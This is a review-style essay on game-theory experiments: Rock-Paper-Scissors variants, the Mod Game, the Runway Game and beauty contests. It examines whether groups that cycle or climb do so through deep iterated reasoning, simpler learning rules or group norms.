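So and Ma show that smoothing can also bring players close to some mixed equilibria, including those of zero-sum games, even if they do not anticipate. These players adjust slowly and choose better options more often, but not always. Steady behaviour in an experiment is therefore weak evidence that people are looking ahead.

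Other researchers doubt that the contrast between stable and unstable games is large. Cason and colleagues describe Tang's 2001 article, apparently about the same experiments, as finding no strong difference. They say the same of *A Simple Test of Learning Theory* (Engle-Warnick and Hopkins, 2006), in which fixed pairs of people played a stable or an unstable game. Average play was close to equilibrium in both games even though the choices contained strong cycles, since players can circle around an equilibrium and still match it on average.

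The experiment by Cason and colleagues avoids this difficulty by adding a strategy called Dumb, which makes the average of the predicted cycle in the unstable game differ from the equilibrium. Players from a single population chose Rock, Paper, Scissors or Dumb. In the stable version, a win paid 150, a tie 60 and a loss nothing. In the unstable version, a win paid 120 and a tie 90, so losing instead of tying lowered a player's payoff by much more than winning raised it. At equilibrium, players choose Dumb with probability one half in both versions. If they learn in a way similar to fictitious play, Dumb's share should approach one half in the stable game and zero in the unstable game's cycle.

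In the main sessions, 144 people in groups of 12 played randomly chosen opponents for up to 80 rounds. In half of the sessions, each point was worth two and a half times as much money as in the others.

| Game | Pay per point | Share choosing Dumb | Fall in how much stated beliefs changed, first to second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable | High | 26% | 2% |
| Unstable | Low | 37% | 20% |
| Stable | High | 38% | 27% |
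| Stable | Low | 42% | 24% |

With high pay, Dumb was significantly less common in the unstable game than in the stable one. Players' beliefs about their opponents also kept changing there, while beliefs in the other conditions became steadier. Equilibrium theory predicts no such difference. But Dumb never came close to disappearing, and its share tended to rise over time even in the unstable game. In longer, 160-round sessions with high pay, Dumb's share in the second half was 33 to 40 per cent in the unstable game and higher in the stable game.

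The participants do not seem to have reasoned much. Cason and colleagues fitted learning models to the participants' choices and estimated that people learned mainly from the payoffs they had received, giving little or no weight to what other choices would have earned. Participants also responded to payoff differences far too weakly for the theory to predict a lasting cycle. For 20 of the 144 people, the researchers could not rule out uniformly random choice.

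Cycles were much clearer in a later experiment that made it easier to react (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2013, *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*). Groups of eight played for three minutes at a time, and each person's score depended on the group's average mix. A coloured map showed what every possible mix would currently earn. In some periods players could change their mix at any moment, and in others only once every nine seconds.

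When players could change at any moment but their mixes moved slowly, the group typically completed about ten loops in three minutes. The loops ran in the predicted direction, and reversed when the experimenters reversed which choice beat which. They were larger in the unstable games but persisted in the stable one, where the group's mix was still about 0.1 from equilibrium in the later periods. The researchers suggest that cycles can persist even in a stable game if players change their mixes in large enough steps.

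When players could change strategy only every nine seconds, Cason and colleagues found no clear cycles in the stable game. But *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) corrects two mathematical mistakes in the method for counting cycles and reports significant cycles in all the games played in separate rounds.

These experiments show that people can cycle without reasoning about each other's reasoning, since the coloured map let them chase high payoffs directly. They do not test whether anticipation would have weakened the cycles. The "stable" and "unstable" labels refer to learning without anticipation, and in a single population a mixed equilibrium can be stable under such learning. Cason and colleagues end by asking whether the cycles would fade if everyone had to choose at once, with some players responding to the group's last mix of strategies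 and others to what they expected those players to do.

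## The Mod Game: groups that cycle around a ring of numbers

The Mod Game provides the main experimental support for the driving view. Players all choose a number at the same time, see what the others chose, and choose again. In Frey and Goldstone's experiment, most groups' choices clustered together and moved around the ring in one direction, and players earned more than they would have by choosing at random. There is good evidence that groups cycle, but weaker evidence that deep reasoning is the cause.

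### Rules and equilibrium

Each player picks one of the 24 numbers on the ring and earns a point for each player whose number is exactly one below hers. For this purpose, 24 counts as one below 1. If Ann chooses 8 and two others choose 7, she earns two points. The two players on 7 lose nothing, so the scoring is positive-sum.

The ring is long so that researchers can tell depths of reasoning apart. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, which has three choices, a player who answers Scissors with Rock might have taken one step of reasoning, or four, or seven. With 24 choices, she would need 25 steps to reach the same answer as a player who took one.

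If everyone chooses each number with probability 1/24, all numbers earn the same on average, so no player can gain by changing strategy. This is the only equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy. Frey and Goldstone describe it as the only equilibrium, but there are others. For example, two players are in equilibrium if one picks at random among the even numbers and the other among the odd ones. Each then scores in an average of one round in 12 instead of one in 24, and would score nothing by switching to the other kind of number. Players do not tend to move in one direction around the ring in either equilibrium.

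A group earns the most if half of its members choose one number and the other half choose the next. Six players split this way earn nine points a round in total. They could share the points fairly by leapfrogging, with the half that is behind moving forward two numbers each round. If all six choose the same number, nobody scores.

### What the groups did

The experiment involved 123 psychology students at Indiana University, although the group sizes in the published table add up to 122. They played in 22 groups of two to ten for 200 rounds, with six seconds for each choice, and missed the deadline in 1.5 per cent of decisions. In 12 of the groups the experimenters reversed the rule, so that players scored by choosing the number one below someone else's. These groups hopped backwards, so players were responding to the scoring rather than to the way the screen looked.

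Frey and Goldstone first tested whether the players chose at random. Each player's choices were less evenly spread than random choices would have been, and choices within a round were closer together. Players also earned $1.33 on average, while random players in groups of these sizes would have earned just under 50 cents.

Players might instead have settled on some other fixed set of probabilities. If they had drawn each choice separately from such a set, forward and backward hops of the same size would have been equally common. But forward hops of 1 to 11 outnumbered backward ones, recorded as hops of 13 to 23, by three to one. A player's hop was also within two numbers of her previous hop 53 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent expected by chance.

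The average hop was 4.7 numbers, which would take a player around the ring in about five rounds, so the researchers looked for a cycle of that length in the players' choices. Because members of a group influence each other, they repeatedly drew one player from each group and analysed those sequences together. The five-round cycle was clearly but not overwhelmingly stronger than in random sequences, with an amplitude of 1.06 compared with 0.82.

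Hops grew by about 1.7 numbers over the session. In the second half, the strongest cycle corresponded to a hop of about seven. The size of the increase is uncertain, because ordinary averages can mislead on a ring. Hops of 23 and 1 are only two apart, for example, but their ordinary average is 12. Frey and Goldstone repeated the estimate with the ring cut at four different places. Three of the cuts gave an increase of between 1.6 and 3.1 numbers, and the fourth gave a decrease of 2.7. They dismiss the decrease as an artefact, which is reasonable because the fourth cut fell among the most common hops, where a player whose hops grew slightly would seem to drop from the top of the scale to the bottom.

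These results exclude more than a quarter of the original 167 participants. Eight people repeated the same choice for 25 or more rounds in a row, and the researchers discarded every session that included one of them. The article reports eight such sessions in its text but seven in its table, with 45 people in total. The exclusion matters because the researchers assume that a player who does no steps of reasoning would also repeat the last choice. With everybody included, the average hop falls to about four, but the cycle and its acceleration remain.

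A few groups did not fit the pattern. Two of the 22 were hard to distinguish from random play, and another took a long time to start cycling. One group settled on a hop of 12, which is halfway round the ring and so has no direction. Another kept accelerating until it appeared to be moving backwards. Among the discarded sessions, two groups seemed to settle on fixed choices. Frey and Goldstone do not claim to know whether hops eventually stop growing. They also accept that the groups could be spiralling very slowly towards equilibrium rather than cycling indefinitely.

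### Converting hops into steps of reasoning

Each best response moves a player one number up the ring. If the anchor is last round's most popular number, a group of level-1 players would circle the ring in 24 rounds and a group of level-2 players in 12. So a hop of 4.7 represents between four and five steps of reasoning, about three times the 1.5 that Camerer and colleagues found in other games.

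Frey and Goldstone instead count two numbers as one step. The hop of 4.7 then becomes 2.35 steps, which is within the usual range. Their 2013 article doesn't explain the factor of two, but their earlier *Going with the group in a competitive game of iterated reasoning* (2011) gives an example. A player on 4 has just lost a point to someone on 5. If she expects him to stay there, she should move to 6. If she thinks he will foresee this and move to 7, she should choose 8, and one more round of the same reasoning takes her to 10.

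Each extra round of "he thinks that I think" contains two best responses, his and hers, so it moves her choice by two numbers. Her choice of 8 is one round beyond her choice of 6, but three best responses away from his last position. The conclusion that people reasoned to a normal depth in the Mod Game depends on counting each pair of best responses as one round.

The growth in hops has the same problem. At two numbers a step, an increase of 1.7 numbers is 0.85 of a step, the figure given in the article's discussion. In the abstract, Frey and Goldstone instead state that players learn an additional half-step, which would be an increase of only one number. The larger figure matches their estimate.

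Even a steady hop is hard to explain as a best response. If a group has been moving five numbers a round and a player expects it to do so again, she should move six to land just ahead of it. If everyone did this, the hop would grow by one number each round, but it grew by only 1.7 numbers in 200 rounds. When players changed their hop, they shortened it 49 per cent of the time. Frey and Goldstone explain this with the theory Nagel preferred for the beauty contest, that players adjust their depth of reasoning up or down to correct their last mistake.

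### An earlier pilot and a later comparison of scoring rules

The earlier article reports a smaller version called the Wheel Game, which 154 students played in 29 sessions. The game had 12 numbered tiles in a grid, with tile 1 counting as one above tile 12. It lasted 60 rounds, and players received course credit but no cash.

The average hop was 4.3 tiles, compared with 5.5 for random play, and it rose from 4.1 in the first half to 4.5 in the second. These averages cover all hops from 0 to 11 tiles and mix deliberate moves with random ones, so they do not show how far a typical player meant to go. Of all hops, 49 per cent were between 1 and 5 tiles forward, compared with 42 per cent expected by chance. Players did tend to move forwards, but much less strongly than in the later, longer game.

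Players scored 0.58 points a round, compared with 0.45 for random play. The groups earned about a third of the maximum, and the best group earned only half of it, so they had not learned to leapfrog. Their choices were more clustered than random ones, but the clustering weakened over time. Frey and Goldstone note that the groups as a whole were starting to look more random while each individual's choices were becoming less random.

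In their later paper on flocking, Frey and Goldstone report a Mod Game experiment with 83 people in 28 groups. The average hop was 2.2 numbers, less than half the average in the 2013 experiment. At two numbers per step of reasoning, this is about one step. They also found weaker flocking under zero-sum scoring, where a player who wins a point takes it from the player she beat, than under positive-sum scoring.

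### Selten's calculation on the ring

Frey and Goldstone present the Mod Game as a challenge to research that follows Selten. Selten did not analyse the game, but his method shows the effect of anticipation under each scoring rule.

Suppose the two populations in his model play the Mod Game. At equilibrium, each number is the choice of 1/24 of each population. Let vᵢ be the amount by which the other population's share on number i exceeds this. With positive-sum scoring, number i pays well when the number below it is popular, so in each round the share of players on i changes by

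ηvᵢ₋₁

where η is again the speed of adjustment. With zero-sum scoring, players on i also lose points to anyone on the number above, so the change is

η(vᵢ₋₁ − vᵢ₊₁)

Now suppose both populations slightly favour one side of the ring, so the popularity of the numbers rises and falls once around it in a single wave. Moving every choice along by one number shifts this wave by 360/24 = 15 degrees.

With positive-sum scoring, each round adds a small copy of the wave, shifted one number forward. Because the shift is so small, the copy overlaps almost completely with the original and reinforces it. The height of the wave is multiplied by

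√(1 + 2η cos 15° + η²)

which is about 1.097 when η is 0.1. Players who anticipate respond to the wave they expect next round. This adds an even smaller copy shifted two numbers forward, which also reinforces the wave and raises the multiplier to about 1.106.

With zero-sum scoring, each round adds a copy shifted forward and subtracts one shifted backward. The two nearly cancel, because the numbers on either side of any player are almost equally popular. Without anticipation the multiplier is

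√(1 + 4η² sin² 15°)

or about 1.0013, and with anticipation it is about 0.9987.

| Scoring | Without anticipation | With anticipation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive-sum | × 1.097, doubles in 7.5 rounds | × 1.106, doubles in 6.9 rounds |
| Zero-sum | × 1.0013, doubles in 518 rounds | × 0.9987, halves in 518 rounds |

In Selten's criterion, μ for this wave is −0.27 with zero-sum scoring, so anticipation can turn growth into decline. With positive-sum scoring, μ is not a real number, so the criterion fails. Narrower waves also shrink under zero-sum scoring if players anticipate and adjust slowly, and some shrink much faster. A wave with six peaks halves in about 35 rounds. The one exception is a pattern in which players overuse every even number equally. Each number then gains from one neighbour exactly what it loses to the other, so the pattern never changes.

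Selten's theorem does not apply to the positive-sum cycles, so they do not refute it. They do count against the broader belief that reasoning about others always leads towards equilibrium. In this game, anticipation makes small departures from equilibrium grow slightly faster. But they grow almost as fast without it, so the calculation gives no reason to think that a group that reasoned less deeply would settle down.

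The weaker flocking under zero-sum scoring also fits the calculation, but it isn't evidence that players anticipate. Zero-sum scoring reduces the growth from about 10 per cent a round to almost nothing, whether players anticipate or merely react to the last round. At such low rates, anticipation would make little difference to a broad wave, even over 200 rounds.

Gradual adjustment cannot explain the size of the hops either. With positive-sum scoring, the peak of the wave moves forward by about 0.09 numbers a round without anticipation and 0.11 with it, while real players jumped several numbers at a time.

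### Reasoning or a rule of thumb

Players had only six seconds a round, and Frey and Goldstone accept that they probably did not work through what the others thought about one another every time. They suggest that the ring offered a shortcut, because a player who wanted to seem one step cleverer only had to move a little further along. They think this behaviour is still evidence about iterated reasoning if players thought that others were reasoning this way, or that others might expect it of them. Participants described such reasoning afterwards, although people's accounts of their own thinking are not always reliable.

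The researchers argue that iterated reasoning "still gives the most compelling conceptual scheme" even if it is not the process behind the decisions. This is a much weaker claim than the one in the article's title, that iterated reasoning drives the cycles, because a useful description of the hops might have nothing to do with their cause.

Players must have paid attention to where the others were, because the groups bunched together and scored more than random players would. The simplest alternative is that each player adds a fixed number to her last choice. Somebody who always moved five numbers ahead would produce a steady hop and a strong cycle without thinking about anyone else, but a group of such players would have no reason to bunch together or outscore random players.

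But paying attention to others does not require reasoning about their reasoning. A player could notice that the group keeps moving about five numbers a round and aim for where it will be next. Frey and Goldstone reply that people who only tracked the group could have learned any hop, including very long or backward ones, whereas most hops were short and forward, as limited reasoning predicts. This is their best argument for reasoning, but it does not rule out tracking. The scoring rewards being one number ahead, so groups are likely to start with short forward hops. Players who track the group's movement would then tend to preserve those hops.

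Another difficulty is the anchor, which treats a repeated choice as zero steps of reasoning. Frey and Goldstone admit that this is hard to defend. They suggest that people might repeat a choice when they have no reason to change it, or that clever players might pretend to be simple ones. Frey reports in his doctoral thesis that some participants "played dead" by staying on one number to attract others, then moved two ahead to beat them. This tactic was uncommon and not very effective, but it means that a player who repeats her choice is not necessarily a shallow reasoner.

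Poor motivation might also have affected the results, as $1.33 is well below what economists usually pay for half an hour. Frey and Goldstone reply that laziness would explain why players failed to reach equilibrium, but not why they did something more profitable instead. They add that some learning models predict cycles precisely when payoffs are low. These replies help explain why poorly paid players might cycle, but they don't show that the players were reasoning deeply, which low pay gave them little incentive to do.

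Experiments on related games show that people can cycle without much reasoning. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, observed persistent cycles when people played Rock-Paper-Scissors against randomly chosen opponents. A model in which a player's next move depends on the result of her last round could account for the cycles. Wagner, in *Essays on Learning and Level-K Reasoning with Evidence from Experimental Games*, gave people enough information to use any level of reasoning in repeated games with mixed equilibria, but they learned to use almost nothing but level 1. Wagner's simulations suggest this is because a level-1 player is difficult to exploit.

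A long hop doesn't prove that a player reasoned through many steps. Wagner's level-1 players can recognise patterns in what others do, so one of them could in principle learn that a group moves five numbers a round and make a long hop in response.

### Simulated players who reason to different depths

Computer simulations can compare groups that differ only in how deeply their members reason, a comparison the experiments lack. In *Theory of mind in the Mod game* (2014), de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij simulated groups of five players over 100 rounds. All players in a group had the same order of theory of mind, from zero (equivalent to level 1) to three.

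A zero-order player learns which numbers are popular and chooses the number just above the one she expects most others to pick. Players differ in how quickly they revise these expectations. A first-order player has a second hypothesis, that the others are choosing as zero-order players would, and each higher order adds another. Players act on whichever hypothesis has best predicted the others' choices so far, so a third-order player may still behave like a zero-order one.

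| Order of the simulated players | Typical hop | Changes in hop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Rare |
| 1 | 1 or 2 | Often switches between longer and shorter hops |
| 2 | Up to 3 | Usually keeps the same hop |
| 3 | Up to 4 | Usually keeps the same hop |

De Weerd and colleagues compared these patterns with data from one of Frey's 100-round experiments, in which people most often moved between zero and four numbers ahead and tended to keep their hop constant. They conclude that people behaved more like second- or third-order players than like lower-order players. They suggest that people may reason more deeply over many rounds, since earlier studies that found shallower reasoning used games played once or only a few times.

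People in that experiment could also ask the computer to pick a random number for them. They did so for 9 per cent of their choices, which suggests that they usually believed they could predict the others. To match this, the simulated players chose at random 9 per cent of the time.

The match is loose. de Weerd and colleagues compared the shapes of the distributions rather than fitting the model to individual players, and even the third-order players varied less than people did. The simulations did not include players who track the group's movement or add a fixed number to their last choice, so they cannot show that theory of mind explains the data better than a simpler rule. Even the third-order players made smaller jumps than the people in the 2013 experiment, who tended to land four to eight numbers ahead.

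The simulations also weaken the driving view in one respect, because even zero-order players keep moving around the ring, one number at a time. Deeper reasoning makes the hops longer and more varied, but is not needed to start the cycle.

### A version with signals

In the ordinary Mod Game, nobody can be sure whether a player is counting steps from her own last number, from somebody else's, or from where she expects the group to be. In 2025, Top, de Weerd and colleagues introduced a two-player version with a visible number to count from, in *Cooperation, Deception and Theory of Mind in a Cyclic Game*. Before each round, one player signals which number she will choose, though she is free to choose another. The players take turns signalling.

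Suppose Ann signals 10. If Bob believes her, he should choose 11. If Ann expects this, she should choose 12, and if Bob expects that, he should choose 13. A signaller who reasons this way will choose a number that is an even distance above the signal, and a receiver will choose one that is an odd distance above it.

The 21 students in the experiment produced this pattern. Signallers' choices peaked at the signal and at two and four numbers above it. Receivers' choices peaked at one number above the signal and at further odd distances. In both roles, the peaks shrank with distance from the signal. When a player's distance from the cooperative choice changed between rounds, it was especially likely to change by two. Top and colleagues conclude that players seldom went beyond second-order theory of mind.

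These peaks are the strongest evidence from any version of the game that people reason in steps. Someone adding a fixed number, or copying the other player's pace, would have no particular reason to favour even distances as signaller and odd ones as receiver. The peaks also lend some support to Frey and Goldstone's practice of counting two numbers as one step, since players in each role moved in twos. But the original game has no signal, and therefore no signaller or receiver.

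Response times also suggest that longer hops require more reasoning. Players took longer over choices further above the signal, with a rank correlation of 0.27 after Top and colleagues excluded cooperative choices and distances over six. The correlation is modest, though, and it pools many choices by the same 21 people, so some of it could arise because the people who made longer hops were slower in general, rather than because each extra step took them longer.

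The signal also made cooperation easy. If signallers chose the number they had signalled and receivers chose the next one, each pair would earn a point every round, and the two players could take turns receiving it. Yet only 334 of 1,200 choices followed this pattern. When two participants played each other, one of them always broke it within the first three rounds. Players scored 0.15 on the researchers' measure of efficiency, where perfect cooperation would score 1 and random play about 0.04.

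Players also made cooperative choices more quickly, so they spent more time on choices that earned them less. The rewards may be partly responsible. Each participant received ten euros whatever the score, and both scores stayed on the screen. In their written answers, 18 of the 21 used words such as "win", "lose" and "opponent", while only three pointed out that both players could earn more by cooperating.

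## The Runway Game: the same behaviour where no equilibrium exists

In the Runway Game, as in the Mod Game, players score by choosing a number exactly one above somebody else's. But the numbers have no upper limit, so choices never wrap around to 1. Frey and Goldstone, who devised both games, report in their paper on flocking that players in both bunched together and moved in short hops, climbing in the Runway Game instead of circling. A group in this game climbs as soon as its members think one step ahead, so the climb is poor evidence that deep reasoning keeps groups moving.

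### Why there is no equilibrium

*Study finds people flock, or behave similarly to others, despite reasoning abilities* (Nikos-Rose, 2018) lists −1, a million and pi among the numbers a player could choose. Suppose Ann and Bob play once. Each does best by choosing the number one above the other's. They cannot both do this, so whatever they choose, at least one of them would gain by changing.

Choosing at random does not produce an equilibrium. With positive-sum scoring, a player who randomises should use only numbers that tie for the highest expected score. Probabilities add to 1, so only finitely many numbers can tie. The group therefore uses some lowest number, which never scores because nobody chooses the number just below it. Any player who uses it would do better by choosing one above a number that another player sometimes chooses.

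With zero-sum scoring, a player gains from players who chose the number one below theirs and loses to those who chose the number one above. If no number had a positive expected score, each number would have to be at least as likely to be chosen as the number two below it. The probabilities could not then all shrink towards zero as the numbers rose, so they could not add up to 1. Every player can therefore always find a number with a positive expected score. In an equilibrium, all players would expect positive scores, which is impossible because the group's scores must add up to zero.

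Both arguments assume that players choose numbers they can write down. If players could draw numbers with infinitely many random decimal places, nobody would choose a number exactly one above anyone else's. Every choice would then earn zero, so drawing numbers this way would technically be an equilibrium.

If players can also choose no number and score zero, there is a more practical equilibrium, in which everyone opts out. When everyone else opts out, there is nobody to beat, so opting out is as good as anything else. This is also the only equilibrium with numbers that people can write down, because as soon as one player sometimes chooses a number, the others can profit by trying to land just above it.

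As in the Mod Game, each step of reasoning raises a player's choice by one. If everyone reasons k steps from last round's number, the group climbs k numbers a round, so an extra step makes it climb faster. The group stays at the same number only if everyone takes zero steps.

### What the groups did

Nikos-Rose reports that Frey and Goldstone studied hundreds of players from student and online pools across their three games. They ran the Runway Game with both positive-sum and zero-sum scoring, and in one version players had the outside option and earned either low or high pay. Hops were larger when players were more experienced, pay was higher or groups were bigger.

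These hops are easier to interpret than those in the Mod Game, where the estimated growth depended on where the researchers cut the ring. The Runway Game uses a straight line, which needs no cut, so the growth with experience is more convincing. It is still uncertain how many steps of reasoning a hop represents, because a hop of four could be four steps or, if two numbers count as one step, only two.

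Groups flocked even though they could have settled at the equilibrium by opting out. The equilibrium is therefore a poor predictor of behaviour in this game, but players were not necessarily making a mistake. With positive-sum scoring, choosing a number can never earn less than opting out and will sometimes earn more. A player can lose by taking part only under zero-sum scoring, and even then opting out would give up a chance to gain from predictable opponents.

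Zero-sum scoring loosened the clusters but left the size of the hops unchanged. The looser clusters can be explained without assuming that players reason deeply. If two players are on 20, two on 22 and one on 21, the player on 21 earns two points with positive-sum scoring. With zero-sum scoring she nets nothing, because she also loses two points to the players on 22. This makes the middle of a crowd less attractive.

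The effect of group size is harder to reconcile with a fixed depth of reasoning, since level-k theory doesn't explain why players would take more steps in larger groups. Players may be counting from the leader, the person who chose the highest number last round. Suppose everyone aims one above the leader but misses by a random amount, with a typical error of two numbers. The leader tends to be further ahead of the average in a larger group, so the average hop would be about 2.1 in a pair, 3.5 in a group of six and 4.1 in a group of ten, although everyone takes just one step.

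### Higher pay and longer hops

Frey and Goldstone dispute the belief that incentives, education and other ways of encouraging rationality suppress complex group behaviour. Players moved faster when they were paid more, which goes against the simplest form of that belief.

The result also helps answer the objection that players in the Mod Game experiment were poorly paid. If groups kept moving only because nobody cared about the money, better pay should have weakened the pattern. Cason and colleagues similarly found that higher pay moved play further from equilibrium in their unstable version of Rock-Paper-Scissors.

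But the Runway Game is an unusually hard test of the idea that incentives stabilise group behaviour. Its only resting point is opting out, which earns nothing, so making points more valuable increases what a player gives up by settling there. In a cobweb market, by contrast, forecasters earn most when the price settles and they predict it correctly. Larger rewards might well stabilise such a market while speeding up the race in the Runway Game.

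A longer hop also does not mean less orderly behaviour, since a group that moves four numbers every round is no further from settling than one that moves three. The pay result is better evidence about the players' thinking. If players were just adding a number out of habit, higher pay would not obviously make that number larger. Better-paid players may have reasoned further, or they may have watched the others more closely and noticed how fast the group was moving.

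### Flocking in old beauty contests

Frey and Goldstone also looked for flocking in the beauty-contest data of Nagel and of Ho and colleagues. Flocking is harder to identify in this game than in the Runway Game. As guesses fall towards zero, they have less room to differ, so they would bunch together even if the players ignored each other.

Suppose three players each multiply their own last guess by two-thirds and pay no attention to anyone else.

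| Round | Ann | Bob | Cara | Highest minus lowest | The same, divided by the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 30 | 15 | 30 | 1 |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| 3 | 20 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 1 |
| 4 | 13.3 | 8.9 | 4.4 | 8.9 | 1 |

The gap between the highest and lowest guess shrinks by 70 per cent in three rounds, and the players' hops become more alike, even though no player has influenced another. Dividing by the average removes this apparent convergence, because the players' relative positions never change.

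Frey and Goldstone corrected for this narrowing and still found some clustering. Members of a group stayed closer together than the fall towards zero alone would have brought them, so they must have been responding to something they had in common.

Players need not have clustered by following each other's reasoning, because they learned the result of every round. If Ann, Bob and Cara had each guessed two-thirds of the first round's average, all three would have chosen 20 in round two. Players would also move closer together under Nagel's preferred explanation. If the last round's target was two steps below the anchor, those who took one step and those who took three have both learned that two would have been better.

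### One contest or three

Game theorists would expect the three games to produce different behaviour. Repeated elimination leads to zero in the beauty contest. The Mod Game has only random equilibria, and the Runway Game has none unless players can opt out. Nikos-Rose reports Frey's view that the games should therefore have evoked different kinds of reasoning but did not.

Frey and Goldstone conclude that players treat all three games as the same contest, in which the aim is to stay a step ahead of everyone else. They call this shared way of seeing a situation a mental model. On their account, sophisticated flocking depends on being able to reason about other people's reasoning and to form a concept that covers games with different rules.

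The games have more in common than their equilibria suggest.

| Game | Best response if the others choose y | Where repeated steps lead |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty contest | Two-thirds of y | Down towards zero |
| Mod Game | y + 1, with 1 after 24 | Round the ring |
| Runway Game | y + 1 | Up without end |

In each game, a player should go a fixed distance beyond the others in a known direction. In the beauty contest, the distance is a ratio, so the steps from 50 to 33, 22 and 15 are equally long on a logarithmic scale, where zero is infinitely far away. The beauty contest is in effect a Runway Game played downwards on that scale, and it has an equilibrium only because the rules allow players to guess zero. If guesses had to be above zero, whoever made the highest guess could always do better with a lower one.

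So the games differ mainly in what happens after many steps, and most people take only a few. A player who thinks two steps ahead from 50, or from 10 on the ring, stops before that difference matters. She could reason about each game separately and still behave similarly in all of them. Similar behaviour in these three games is therefore weak evidence for the shared mental model, though it may exist. A stronger test would add a game in which getting ahead loses, such as one that rewards people for matching each other, to see whether experienced players still try to get ahead.

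An even simpler account is that players imitate the group and add a number. Suppose three players are on 4, 7 and 10, and each moves to the group's average plus three. They all choose 10 in the next round and 13 in the round after. Their first hops are 6, 3 and 0, and their second hops are all 3. Frey and Goldstone define flocking as sharing both choices and hop sizes, but players who choose the same number as each other in two consecutive rounds must have made the same hop. Matching hops are therefore not separate evidence that players have matched their reasoning.

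Players cluster because they imitate one another, and the clusters climb because players add to the numbers they copy. This doesn't explain why they add as much as they do. Someone who expected the others to repeat their choices would add only one, so a larger addition suggests that players expect the group to move. As in the Mod Game, they could have learned this by watching, and the increase with experience also fits that explanation.

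### What repeated play permits

A repeated game can have an equilibrium even if a single round has none. The folk theorems are results about games repeated with no known last round. Roughly, they show that if players care enough about the future, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, provided each player earns more on average than the others could force her down to. Players keep to the pattern because they would lose future gains by deviating.

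In the Runway Game with an outside option and positive-sum scoring, two players could take turns at being one ahead. Suppose it is Bob's turn, so Ann is due to choose 5 and Bob 6. Ann could cheat by choosing 7 and score a point now, but if Bob then opted out for good, she would score nothing afterwards. If she waits, she can expect a point in every second round for as long as the game lasts. Waiting is at least as good as cheating if the chance of another round is always about 62 per cent or higher.

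This is a real objection to saying the game has no equilibrium, because a steady climb may itself be part of an equilibrium when play continues indefinitely. But it explains little about what people did. The same theorems also allow players to take turns on two fixed numbers or leap a thousand numbers at a time, so they give no reason to expect short hops.

They also don't cover zero-sum scoring. If players can opt out, each can guarantee herself zero from any point onwards, and nobody can expect more because the group's scores add up to zero. Players therefore can't use future play to reward or punish each other, so the only equilibrium is for everybody to opt out in every round. Without the outside option, repeated play has no equilibrium. Yet the hops were the same size under zero-sum scoring, so their size cannot come from an unspoken agreement to share the points.

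A known last round would rule out such agreements even with positive-sum scoring. In that round, players with the outside option would have no future gains to protect and so no reason to cooperate. Working backwards, they would find no reason to cooperate in any earlier round either.

### Whether a steady climb is complex

Behaviour in the Runway Game is complex by Frey and Goldstone's definition, because it arises from the players' interactions and the group never converges on a fixed set of choices. The choices climb steadily without returning to earlier numbers, so they don't form a cycle, and they show no sign of chaos.

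The group's behaviour isn't hard to predict either. Adding its typical hop to its last average usually gives a number close to the next average, even if individual choices vary. Once the hop stops changing, the group has settled in one sense, since its members are repeating a rule instead of a number. Hops grow with experience, so a group may take a long time to settle even in this sense, but slow acceleration is also easy to forecast.

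This limits what we can learn from the game about the crowd panics and market bubbles that Nikos-Rose uses to introduce the research. A climbing group resembles the part of a bubble in which each buyer pays more because she expects others to pay even more. But the hard part is predicting when a bubble will burst, and the game doesn't model that. Buyers eventually run out of money or lose confidence, whereas players on the runway can always go one higher at no cost.

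## Does a group norm set how deeply people reason?

Groups circle the ring or climb the runway faster when their members make longer hops, so whatever limits people's depth of reasoning may also limit the group's speed. Players rarely seem to take more than three steps. Frey and Goldstone propose that the group helps set this limit by developing a norm for how many steps members expect each other to take. In their data, members of a group do come to make similar hops, but people who learn from the same results would also do so without a norm. Other experiments suggest that people stop early partly because they can't go further and partly because they don't expect others to.

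### Three reasons to stop early

The simplest explanation is that people cannot reason any more deeply. Working out what Ann thinks Bob thinks Ann thinks is hard, and a player may lose track after two or three steps. If so, her depth of reasoning should be about the same whoever she plays, and should increase only with teaching, practice or effort.

Another possibility is that people could reason more deeply but see no point. A player who expects the others to take one step of reasoning does best to take two, even if she could take ten. If so, she should reason more deeply when she learns that her opponents are experts.

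Frey and Goldstone themselves explain depth of reasoning as a group custom. A group that plays together for many rounds may settle on a depth that reflects its history more than its members' abilities, so the same person would reason to different depths in different groups. A custom would work partly through what players expect of each other, as in the explanation based on belief, but the group would create those expectations and hold its members to them.

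A group norm cannot fully explain how deeply people reason, because strangers playing a single round of the beauty contest also tend to stop after a few steps. A norm could only explain how deeply people reason once the group has some history.

### The evidence for a norm

Frey and Goldstone looked for norms in their Mod Game and Runway Game experiments and in the old beauty-contest data. Typical hops varied widely between groups but were similar within them. A member's median hop predicted the median hop of the rest of the group, and members' hops became more alike over the rounds. These patterns disappeared when Frey and Goldstone shuffled players at random into artificial groups.

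The chi-squared statistic used to test each effect compares how well a model fits the data with and without that effect. Chance alone would produce a value above 11 less than once in a thousand tests. The statistic was 16.8 for the link between a member's hop and the rest of the group's, and 171 for the fall in variation over time. The tests on reshuffled groups passed the same threshold. These figures measure how strong the evidence for an effect is, but not how large the effect is.

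In the Runway Game, larger groups made longer hops, but group size does not explain the link there. In a separate analysis that allowed for group size and experience, players still made longer hops when the rest of their group did.

The two exceptions were Nagel's beauty contest and the zero-sum version of the Mod Game. The beauty contest lasted only four rounds, so each player made only three hops, which left little time for a norm to form or for researchers to detect it. In the zero-sum Mod Game, the differences between members' hops grew over time. This is a more serious problem for the norm claim. If players simply did what their group expected, it is not obvious why taking points from the losers should make members' hops diverge. The result is easier to explain if players respond to payoffs, because predictable players lose more points when opponents can take them away.

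### Players who meet in the middle

In Frey and Goldstone's example, a player who starts at depth 1 and another who starts at depth 5 both end up at depth 3. They could get there by each moving one step towards the other after every round. The table uses Frey and Goldstone's rule that each step of reasoning lengthens a hop in the Mod Game by two numbers.

| Round | Ann's depth | Bob's depth | Ann's hop | Bob's hop |
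|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

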